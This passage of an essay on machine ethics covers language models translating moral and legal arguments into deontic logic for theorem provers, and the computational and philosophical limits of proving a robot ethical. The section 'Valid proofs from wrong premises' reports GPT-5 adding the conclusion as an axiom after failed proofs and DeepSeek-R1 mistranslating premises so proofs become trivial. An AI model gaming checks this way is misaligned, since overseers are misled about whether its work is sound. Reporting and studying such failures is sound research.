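The closest thing to practical use is a research project on inferring people's mental health from their financial data. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) uses deontic temporal logic to state ethical requirements for the researchers' own ongoing study. They identified the issues through their institution's ethics review, a data protection assessment, the research literature and the EU AI Act. The formulas cover data collection and model building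 but not deployment, because most research of this kind has not reached that stage.

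## Language models that translate moral arguments into logic, 2024 to 2026

For nearly all the systems described so far, people wrote the premises by hand. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) report in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* that an experienced coder can formalise only four or five pages of law a day, and that burnout is a serious concern. Bringsjord and colleagues allowed for up to four million formulas in a real hospital application, too many to write by hand at anything near that rate.

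Several groups have started to use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to translate moral arguments into formulas, while a theorem prover still does the proving. Language models handle ordinary prose well but can make mistakes in long deductions, and provers have the opposite strengths.

### Translate, prove, revise

An early system for ethics was Logic-Explainer, from Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. Its task is to explain why an act is wrong. Given the statement "I crushed the frog", it works like this:

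1. A language model (GPT-3.5) guesses which moral norm the act violates and writes an explanation.
2. The model translates the explanation into rules in the programming language Prolog, such as "frogs are animals".
3. A solver tries to prove a violation from these rules and some fixed ones, such as "physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care".
4. If the solver finds no proof, or proves a different violation, the model adds missing premises, revises its guess and tries again.

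Three rounds of revision raised the share of valid explanations from 40.4% to 65.1% on 166 easier statements and from 31.7% to 55.2% on 145 harder ones. Accuracy at naming the violated norm rose much less, from 54.5% to 57.6% on the easier statements and from 54.1% to 59.1% on the harder ones. An explanation counted as valid if the solver's result matched the model's own guess, so the revisions mostly made explanations fit the guesses, including wrong ones.

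The frog proof shows that a valid explanation could still rest on loose reasoning. The solver treats two terms as the same if their meanings are similar enough. It derived that crushing is compression, that compression is a pushing force, and that a pushing force is close enough to physical harm. The same steps would show that hugging a dog violates the norm of care.

### Four logics and 103 cases

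*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) described a later program that used Isabelle/HOL but still translated everything into first-order logic. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (January 2026), Ali Farjami, Luca Redondi and Marco Valentino extended it with embeddings from LogiKEy so that the user can choose the logic. Each case consists of premises, a hypothesis and an explanation that is supposed to connect them. The language model translates all three. Isabelle checks the syntax, tests whether the premises and explanation are consistent, and then tries to prove the hypothesis. If a step fails, the model is told which one and rewrites the explanation, up to three times.

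Farjami and colleagues wrote or adapted 103 cases, 47 of them bioethical. Twelve of the bioethical cases apply a single principle, 22 involve competing or defeated reasons, and 13 are about euthanasia. They tested two models, GPT-4o and one they call DeepSeek-V1, with four logics. The number of cases in which GPT-4o reached a valid explanation was:

| Type of case | Cases | First-order logic | SDL | System E | Carmo and Jones |
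|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense | 10 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default assumptions | 17 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Necessity and obligation | 24 | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics | 47 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |

SDL had the best overall result, solving 80 cases (77.67%) with GPT-4o. With DeepSeek the totals were 44, 79, 62 and 63. First-order logic did worst on the bioethical cases with both models, so an obligation operator helps there. Carmo and Jones's logic solved three more bioethical cases than SDL with GPT-4o and one fewer with DeepSeek, so the choice between those two is less clear. SDL's overall lead with GPT-4o comes from the cases about necessity and obligation, some of which test principles built into SDL, such as "what is obligatory is permitted".

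The models also made more syntax errors in the richer logics. DeepSeek made them in 19.4% of its attempts with Carmo and Jones's logic and 16.5% with system E, compared with 7.8% for SDL and 3.9% for first-order logic. GPT-4o's rates, in the same order, were 5.8%, 12.6%, 1.9% and 2.9%.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) performed best despite its paradoxes. A case counts as a success once the hypothesis has a proof from consistent premises, so a logic gets no credit for blocking a bad inference. The SDL translations also have no quantifiers. The model is instructed to use a single letter for each action, so "respect others' autonomy" and "give this treatment" become unrelated letters, and the explanation has to supply any connection between them.

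OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the DeepSeek model dates from around the start of that year. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 36% of a set of law school admission logic puzzles by reasoning in ordinary language, while the newer Kimi-K2.5 solved 96%. The bioethics results therefore probably understate what current models can do, though moral arguments, unlike these puzzles, usually leave some premises unstated.

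### The patient with a fever

In one of the bioethical cases, a patient refuses a simple, life-saving treatment while severely confused by a high fever. Two further premises are that you should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The hypothesis is that you ought to give the treatment. According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, but this patient is not competent to refuse, so only the reason to treat remains.

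Only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid explanation. With first-order logic and SDL, the model hid "is a reason for" inside a predicate or a sentence letter, which cut it off from the obligation operator. With system E, the model began with a conditional obligation but replaced it with a sentence letter during revision. With Carmo and Jones's logic, it kept both reasons as conditional obligations and added a premise: when a refusal is not autonomous, the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence". Let r be "the patient refuses", b "the treatment would save the patient's life", n "the refusal is not autonomous" and t "you give the treatment". In outline:

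1. O(¬t/r) (the reason not to treat)
2. O(t/b) (the reason to treat)
3. O(t/n) (the added premise)
4. n (the patient is confused)
5. You ought to give the treatment (from 3 and 4, by factual detachment)

Lines 3 and 4 imply the conclusion whether or not the treatment does any good, so most of the argument is unnecessary. The English version of line 3 mentions life-saving treatment, but the formula does not.

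The formulas also fail to express that the patient's confusion defeats the reason not to treat. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a conditional obligation stays in force when facts are added, as long as someone can still fulfil it. Line 1 therefore covers confused patients who refuse as well as competent ones. If the refusal is as settled a fact as the confusion, the rule that gave line 5 also implies that you ought *not* to give the treatment. The logic allows such conflicts, so a consistency check would not reveal the problem.

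In verifying the explanation, Isabelle showed only that the hypothesis follows from the premises together with whatever the model added. As with Gewirth's argument, the right extra premise can make any argument valid. GPT-4o's first revision in SDL came close to asserting the conclusion. It stated that you should treat the patient if the benefit matters most and the reason against treating no longer counts. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, by contrast, chose their extra axiom themselves and defended it in print.

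Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how the cases should be decided and did not assess whether people would find the added premises natural. The loop is still useful because it finds the gap in an argument and proposes a sentence to fill it. A doctor who thinks the family should decide for a confused patient can read line 3 and reject it. But this only works if someone reads the added premises, and the point of automating the translation was to handle more premises than people have time to write.

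### Complaints to a phone company

Legal rules are a better test of translation accuracy than moral arguments, because experts have already formalised some of them. Horner and colleagues had language models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible deontic logic, in which rules can have exceptions. For example:

r₁: complaint(x) ⇒ O ¬close(x)

r₂: complaint(x), consent(x) ⇒ P close(x)

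r₂ > r₁

The company must not close a complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents. The last line means that r₂ prevails when the two rules conflict. A conclusion is provable if a rule for it applies and every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule that does apply. Learning that the customer consents therefore removes the obligation without causing a contradiction. The case of the feverish patient needs this kind of reasoning.

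All the models' labels for obligation, permission and prohibition were correct, but the models did less well on whole rules. The experts' version had 52 rules, and no model matched more than 36 of them (69%) in both conditions and conclusion. At best, 81% of the rules a model produced had a match. If four in five rules are right and the errors are independent, a proof that uses five rules has about a one in three chance of using only correct rules.

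Some errors would be easy to overlook. The models gave the same condition different names in different rules, such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", and a prover treats these as unrelated. Where one clause referred to another, the models used a name for "complied with that clause" that appeared nowhere else, so the rule could never apply. The code contained few cases where one rule prevails over another, so the models did not have to state these priorities, and the most distinctive part of the logic remains untested.

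A model's formalisation can differ from the experts' without being wrong. Horner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders formalised the same parts of the Australian Copyright Act. Working independently, the coders agreed on the meaning of about 3% of their rules. After settling on a shared vocabulary, they agreed on 26% to 53%. No model could match all three coders, so it is hard to define full accuracy.

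Two other studies found similar weaknesses. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) reports that models produce rules that look right but often overgeneralise, oversimplify or add unwarranted inferences. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) describes "Silent Scope Omission", in which a model reaches a plausible decision but skips an exception nested inside another rule. On a hospital ward, such a mistake would go unnoticed until the exception applied to a patient.

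### DeonticBench

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It has 6,232 tasks on American federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model can answer directly or translate the rules and facts into a Prolog program that computes the answer. Despite its name, the benchmark tests the translation of rules more than the logic of obligation, because many of the answers are sums of money and Prolog has no obligation operator.

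Translation helped in some domains and hurt in others. These are scores on the hard subsets, where the translating models saw no worked examples. The tax calculation scores are percentages of correct answers, and the others are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall:

| Task | Model | Answering directly | Translating into Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculation | GPT-5.1 | 15.9 | 44.0 |
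| Tax calculation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 |
| Yes-or-no tax questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 | 43.9 |
| Housing law | GPT-5.1 | 18.4 | 41.2 |

Many of the programs ran without errors but gave wrong answers. In the housing cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was encoding the facts of the case incorrectly. Even a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct translation, since a faulty program can easily get a yes-or-no question right.

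In June 2026 the same group tested whether models do better when they can search the statute instead of receiving all of it at once (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026, *DAR*). With search, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%. Several open-weight models got worse, but the largest Qwen3.5 model improved from 53% to 77%. These models answered directly, without translating anything into logic, so it remains unclear how much a formal translation would help the strongest models.

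### Valid proofs from wrong premises

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models cheat by changing the premises until a proof goes through. They had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean and prove them. When a model did both steps in one pass, they found little sign of cheating. The models usually reported failure when they could not find a proof, even when the instructions hinted at a less literal translation. But in at least one case, DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated a conclusion, taking "a design by Max" to mean a design that Max adores. Lean accepted the proof, and another language model acting as judge missed the mistake.

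The results were worse when the model had to settle on a translation first and then prove the conclusion from it. GPT-5 added axioms at the second stage in 107 of 909 runs, usually after a proof attempt had failed. In 59 of the 105 additions that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place, and the conclusion was about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 translated both into the same formula, which made the proof trivial.

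These problems have fixed premises, so an added axiom is plainly an error. In the bioethics experiment, the model was supposed to add premises, so the same behaviour is harder to criticise or detect there.

### Checks on the translation

Comparing the axioms before and after the proof catches additions like GPT-5's, but not premises that were wrong from the start. Kim and colleagues also asked the models to prove each conclusion and, separately, its negation. If both attempts succeed, at least one translation is wrong or the original premises are contradictory. This test would also be useful for moral arguments. If a program can produce one verified explanation for treating the feverish patient and another for not treating, its output is no reason to prefer either choice. Farjami and colleagues do not report such a test.

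Another approach is to generate many translations and discard the bad ones. Ni and colleagues had GPT-4 produce 20 translations of each law school puzzle. They discarded those that made every answer impossible or allowed more than one, and took a vote among the rest. This filtering raised accuracy from 45% to 78%. The method relies on each puzzle having exactly one right answer. A moral dilemma may have several permissible options, and in that case the filter would discard the accurate translations.

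*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation with a conventional program instead of a language model judge. The program uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out the possible logical readings of a sentence, then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. It made no mistakes on 2,000 deliberately difficult pairs of sentences and formulas, half of them wrong. The best language model judge accepted half of the wrong formulas, though Clark and Katz tested only small models as judges.

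When Clark and Katz required their program to certify every premise before a solver could use any of them, all the resulting answers were correct, but between 30% and 75% of the problems got no answer. The program handles only a simple part of first-order logic, without operators for obligation or belief. It also accepts any reading the grammar allows, including ones the speaker is unlikely to have meant. If someone extended it to obligations, it would presumably accept both "for every patient who asks, it is obligatory to answer that patient" and "it is obligatory that every patient who asks gets an answer" as translations of the same instruction, and someone at the hospital would still have to choose between them.

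## Limits of proving that a machine acts ethically

Even if the translation into logic were perfect, a proof about a robot's ethics would have limits. Some come from the theory of computation and would remain even if everyone agreed about right and wrong, while others come from ethics and could not be removed by infinitely fast computers.

### Permission by absence of proof

Some formal principles make an act's permissibility depend on the absence of a proof. Clause F1 of double effect, once its stray negation is removed, requires that there be no proof that the act is prohibited, and F3b requires that there be no proof that the agent intends a bad effect. Olson counts a maxim as permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal law.

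A program can confirm that a proof exists by finding it. In a logic with "for all" and "there exists", however, no program can confirm in every case that there is none. To see why, take any sentence A of first-order logic and give a robot a single rule:

A → O ¬Open(door)

The prohibition follows if A is valid. Otherwise, there is a model in which A is false and the robot opens the door in an ideal world, so the prohibition does not follow. A program that could always confirm the absence of a prohibition could therefore be run alongside an ordinary prover to determine whether any given sentence A is valid, which Church and Turing proved no program can do.

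When a prover reaches its time limit, it has not established whether the act is permissible. If the robot treats a time-out as permission, it may do something that a slightly longer search would have shown to be forbidden. Treating a time-out as a prohibition seems safer, but in Olson's logic it can make an act both impermissible and obligatory. The logic counts a maxim as impermissible if one cannot prove it permissible, and an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is impermissible. If the prover times out both on giving Ana a drug to relieve her pain and on withholding it for the same purpose, both count as impermissible, and giving the drug is therefore also obligatory.

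Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their logic is undecidable. They are "cautiously optimistic" because people who verify software face the same difficulty and often succeed, and they suggest building a library of common proof patterns. This is a reasonable answer for a clause such as F2, which requires a proof, but it helps much less with F1 and F3b, which require that no proof exist. For those clauses, a better library would only make a failed search stronger evidence that there is no proof. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that ShadowProver verified F1 and F3b for the trolley cases, but they don't report whether it exhausted the possible proofs or reached a time limit.

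A better remedy is to have the robot look for a countermodel to the prohibition with a model finder, instead of waiting for a proof search to fail. A countermodel here is a model of the robot's premises in which the robot performs the act in an ideal world. If the countermodel is finite, a second program can check it. The method fails when every countermodel is infinite, as with the nurses who each answer to another nurse.

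If only finite models counted, since every hospital is finite, a program that tries larger and larger models would eventually confirm every permission. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true in all finite models, so some prohibitions would be impossible to confirm. This restriction works for a robot that acts only after finding a model for the act, because a forbidden act never has one. It works less well when the robot has a duty to act, because a duty is a prohibition on doing nothing and so may be impossible to confirm.

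### Languages small enough to decide

Engineers can also restrict the language until it is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows. Propositional logic is decidable, but larger decidable languages with both quantifiers and modal operators are hard to find. First-order logic with only one-place predicates, such as "x is ill", is decidable because it cannot express relations between things. Adding a modal operator makes it undecidable because, as Saul Kripke noticed, ◇(P(x) ∧ Q(y)) behaves like a relation between x and y, and with enough possible worlds it can imitate any relation. Rybakov and Shkatov (2017), in *Undecidability of first-order modal and intuitionistic logics with two variables*, showed that for most of the modal logics they studied, two variables and a single one-place predicate are enough for undecidability.

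*Bundled fragments of first-order modal logic* (Padmanabha, Ramanujam and Wang, 2018) lists known results and adds new ones for languages in which every quantifier must come directly before a modal operator. In a "growing" domain, everyone who exists at a world also exists at the worlds accessible from it, which may contain more people.

| Restriction | Domain | Decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| One-place predicates only | fixed | no |
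| One variable only | fixed or growing | yes |
| "For all" always followed by □, one-place predicates only | fixed | no |
| "There is" always followed by □, any predicates | fixed | yes |
| Either quantifier, always followed by □, any predicates | growing | yes |
| At most one free variable inside each modal operator, within a decidable part of first-order logic | fixed or growing | often |

The sentence "everyone alive ought to have clean water", ∀x O G(x), has "for all" directly before O. The choice between fixed and varying populations bears on duties to people who do not exist yet. According to the table, it can also determine whether a program is sure to reach an answer, although Padmanabha and colleagues proved the results about paired quantifiers for a basic modal logic without axiom D.

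The restriction in the last row permits a duty to answer each patient, but excludes this rule:

∀x∀y (Assigned(x, y) → O Visits(x, y))

In words, every nurse ought to visit each patient assigned to them. Two variables, x and y, are free inside O, and most duties that one person owes to another have this form. An engineer can avoid the problem by writing a separate rule for each nurse by name, but must then rewrite the code when someone new joins the staff. *Decidability in First-Order Modal Logic with Non-Rigid Constants and Definite Descriptions* (2025) extends the decidable languages to cover descriptions such as "the nurse on duty", which pick out different people in different worlds. Limiting the number of worlds also helps. *Algorithmic complexity of monadic multimodal predicate logics with equality* (2023) points out that Kripke's trick no longer works with finitely many worlds, even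 if there are infinitely many individuals.

### No single test for every program

A hospital may want to know whether a piece of software will ever give morphine without approval. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that applies to all questions of this kind. If a property depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

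No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever gives an unapproved dose. Such a checker could solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether an arbitrary program eventually stops, and Turing proved that no program can solve it. To find out whether a program p halts on input i, we could write a controller that first runs p on i and then gives everyone morphine without approval. The controller gives an unapproved dose exactly if p halts on i, so the checker would tell us whether p halts.

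Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, built a moral dilemma on the same foundation. An engineer, who may be malicious, has written the software for a railway switch and gives a robot the source code. The robot must keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. Otherwise it must release her and let her install the software. She promises, truthfully, that the software always finishes quickly. The source code contains all the information needed to identify the right choice, but no robot that runs on a program can identify it in every case.

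Checking whether software is safe can require solving the halting problem even when the software always finishes. Englert and colleagues show this with software that simulates another program, q, for one step per bit of its input. If q halts during the simulation, the software sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it leaves the switch alone. The software always finishes quickly, but there is an input that makes it dangerous if and only if q eventually halts.

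This refutes the claim that a robot could always recognise the right act, but it is a weaker objection to machine ethics in general. Englert and colleagues concede that such cases might be rare, and they deliberately leave open whether a human guard would do better. The dilemma also depends on the robot having only two options. If it could release the engineer and refuse to install the software until she proved it safe, it would not need to solve the halting problem.

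They make a similar recommendation themselves, that producers of intelligent machines be required to supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They oppose autonomous weapons and worry that governments could cite undecidability to excuse a war crime as "*provably* unavoidable". Requiring a proof would weaken that excuse, because a government that used a weapon without one could have chosen not to use it.

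### Programs built to be verified

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers can limit themselves to a narrower class. *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable* (Brennan, 2023) accepts that compliance can be decided for some systems on some inputs, but not always. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building systems from parts proven to have a given property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

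Melo and colleagues also describe a filter for any AI model that always halts. A "judge" function examines each output and, if it disapproves, the system returns a default output that the judge approves, so it never returns anything the judge rejects. This requires an acceptable default for every input, and on a hospital ward there may not be one, since withholding morphine can also be wrong. A judge that looks at one output at a time will also miss two doses that are safe separately but fatal together. Melo and colleagues accept that running a model in a loop can break the guarantee, and regard defining the judge as the main difficulty in practice.

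They go too far in suggesting that a system's other properties become decidable once it is guaranteed to halt. The railway software always halts, but its safety is still undecidable. Their argument works for models whose inputs also have a fixed length, because a checker could in principle try every input, though they acknowledge that this is rarely practical. There are about 10³⁰¹ possible messages of just 125 eight-bit characters.

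Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that checking one finite system does not cover what it becomes after modifying itself. No algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. The paper concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting guarantees.

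That does not follow for systems designed with the problem in mind. If a system can rewrite everything except its filter, and the filter cuts off any computation that runs too long, every later version will still satisfy the judge. Such a filter does stop the system from changing itself in arbitrary ways, which Gumbau Mezquita treats as a sacrifice, but a hospital has little use for a robot that can rewrite its own safety checks.

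### From facts to obligations

Given a proof that a robot ought to do something, one can ask which premise the "ought" came from. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers usually turn this complaint into Hume's law, the principle that purely factual premises never imply a moral conclusion. If Hume's law is true, a robot cannot derive its duties from sensor data alone.

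In 1960, Arthur Prior published an apparent counterexample to Hume's law, which says that factual premises alone cannot imply a moral conclusion. "Tea-drinking is common in England" implies "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot". If the second sentence is moral, a factual sentence has implied a moral one. If it is factual, we can combine it with another factual sentence, "Tea-drinking is not common in England", and reach the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

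Gillian Russell, in work with Greg Restall and later in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), defends a more exact version of the law. Roughly, a sentence is descriptive if changing which worlds are ideal, adding new worlds if necessary, never affects whether it is true as long as the facts stay the same. It is normative if, whenever it is true, some such change would make it false. Prior's "or" sentence is neither. It is not normative, because no change of ideals makes it false where tea-drinking is common, and it is not descriptive, because a change of ideals can make it false where tea-drinking is not common.

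With these definitions, no consistent set of descriptive sentences implies a normative one:

1. Suppose it did, and take a model in which all the descriptive premises are true.
2. The normative conclusion is then true in that model too.
3. Change the ideal worlds so that the conclusion becomes false.
4. The premises are still true, because they are descriptive, so they did not imply the conclusion after all.

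The argument assumes that one can change the ideals freely. But if "ought implies can" is an axiom, a robot that cannot lift Ana has no duty to lift her. The logic itself then connects facts to duties, which is another reason to doubt that a deontic logic can be morally neutral.

The formal work on Gewirth and Kant has not derived moral conclusions from nonmoral premises alone. The Gewirth proof needed an axiom that leads from what is good for an agent to what ought to be. Olson derives moral verdicts from background facts that contain no moral terms, but only by adding the universal law test as a rule. Olson calls it Kant's "central moral axiom" and agrees that people have to give machines some moral axioms. Needing such axioms is hardly a defect, since engineers also need premises from physics to prove that a bridge will stand.

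### Disagreement and mistaken facts

Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is correct, so a proof from utilitarian premises gives a Kantian no reason to accept its conclusion. One cautious response is to let a robot do only what every serious theory permits. This works for most tasks on a hospital ward, but if one theory requires a lie and another forbids it, the robot has no permitted option. Another response is to give each theory a weight and choose the act with the best weighted total. This requires a common scale for harms such as a broken promise and an hour of pain, and both the scale and the weights are further moral premises.

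Factual premises can be wrong too. In another of the dilemmas by Englert and colleagues, a villain is pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and the only way to stop her is to shoot. The agent does not know that the switch has rusted and will not move. A robot in this position could have a flawless proof that it ought to shoot, but shooting would injure her without protecting anyone. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their version of double effect cannot handle uncertainty, and they assume that a suitable utility function exists.

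Engineers can partly protect a proof against such errors by making it cover a range of values. If a scale is accurate to within two kilograms, they can prove that a dose is safe for every weight within two kilograms of the reading. Quantifiers are well suited to expressing such ranges. But the method covers only the errors that someone thought to include. If a model of the railway leaves out rust, a proof based on that model does not account for it.

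### Can a finite code capture morality?

Some philosophers, called particularists, doubt that anyone could write down all the moral premises, even without disagreement or time pressure. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Moral reasons can change with context in a similar way. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but perhaps not if they stole it from a library. On a ward, Ana's request for morphine normally counts in favour of giving it, but it may count against if she is addicted.

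Particularists conclude that no finite set of principles can specify what matters in every case. A competent nurse notices what matters in the case at hand without needing a principle.

Default reasoning provides a good reply to the first part of the argument. Horty, who treats reasons as defaults, discusses Dancy's example of the drug. One default leads from "it looks red" to "it is red". Learning about the drug switches that default off and activates another, which leads from "it looks red" to "it is blue". A consideration can therefore count for a conclusion in one case and against it in another, even though exact rules determine which. Dancy can answer that exceptions have their own exceptions, without end. The reply also makes computation harder, because a program has to establish that nothing defeats a default before applying it. With quantifiers, this again means showing that no proof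 exists.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a different objection in 2000. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which would be mysterious if right acts had no pattern in common. A particularist could grant that there is a pattern but deny that anyone can state it, much as people recognise faces without being able to say how. A neural network might learn such a pattern, but that would not help anyone who wants a proof, because a theorem prover can only work with explicit sentences.

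The most practical reply is that a code can be useful without covering every decision. A hospital can prove that its robot never gives a drug to a patient with a recorded allergy to it, and leave harder decisions to the staff. Even this rule may have exceptions, such as when the patient will die without the drug. But a particularist can still accept it as a policy, because following it may cause fewer deaths than letting the robot look for exceptions.

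Miles Brundage's 2014 survey, *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, similarly concludes that machine ethics may make ethical behaviour more likely but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent and the complexity of the world. This seems right about ethical behaviour as a whole. A guarantee is still possible for a partial code, but it covers only whether the robot follows that code.

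### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, the effort of writing formal proofs was also a serious limit. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean in 24 days. The following month, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry in about 16 million lines.

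A hospital application as large as Bringsjord and colleagues allowed for no longer looks impossible. Proofs that are easier to produce also strengthen the reply to Rice's theorem, because if agents can write a proof that a program meets its specification, a hospital can reasonably refuse any software that comes without one.

More agents may make time-outs rarer, but they do not make an undecidable logic decidable or supply moral premises. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues point out in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checks every logical step. A mathematician can therefore trust the result without reading millions of lines of proof, but must still trust Lean, read the theorem's statement and definitions, and confirm that nobody added an axiom. In an ethical code for a hospital, each rule and each fact about the ward is a premise that Lean would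 accept without proof. If agents wrote a million of these premises, nobody could read them all. A theory with only a few axioms, such as Gewirth's or Kant's, would be easier to read, but critics dispute those axioms.

The mathematical projects also had a standard for correcting mistakes, because everyone agreed on what the theorem was. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed repair, and for the most serious one the team used a different route to the same theorem. By contrast, when Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found a gap in Gewirth's argument, they could fill it only with a premise that critics reject. Even in mathematics, it is difficult to judge whether code is faithful to the original text. A team led from Tsinghua University, formalising part of the same classification, counted this among its four main technical problems. Its system stops and asks a person when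 in doubt, according to Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

Agents could be more useful for finding faults in a code before anyone adopts it. Short proofs were enough to derive the conclusions that Mary ought to be killed and that Ana has a right to be in prison. A large team of agents could derive thousands of consequences from a proposed hospital code and show the strangest to the staff, who would still have to recognise which are wrong.
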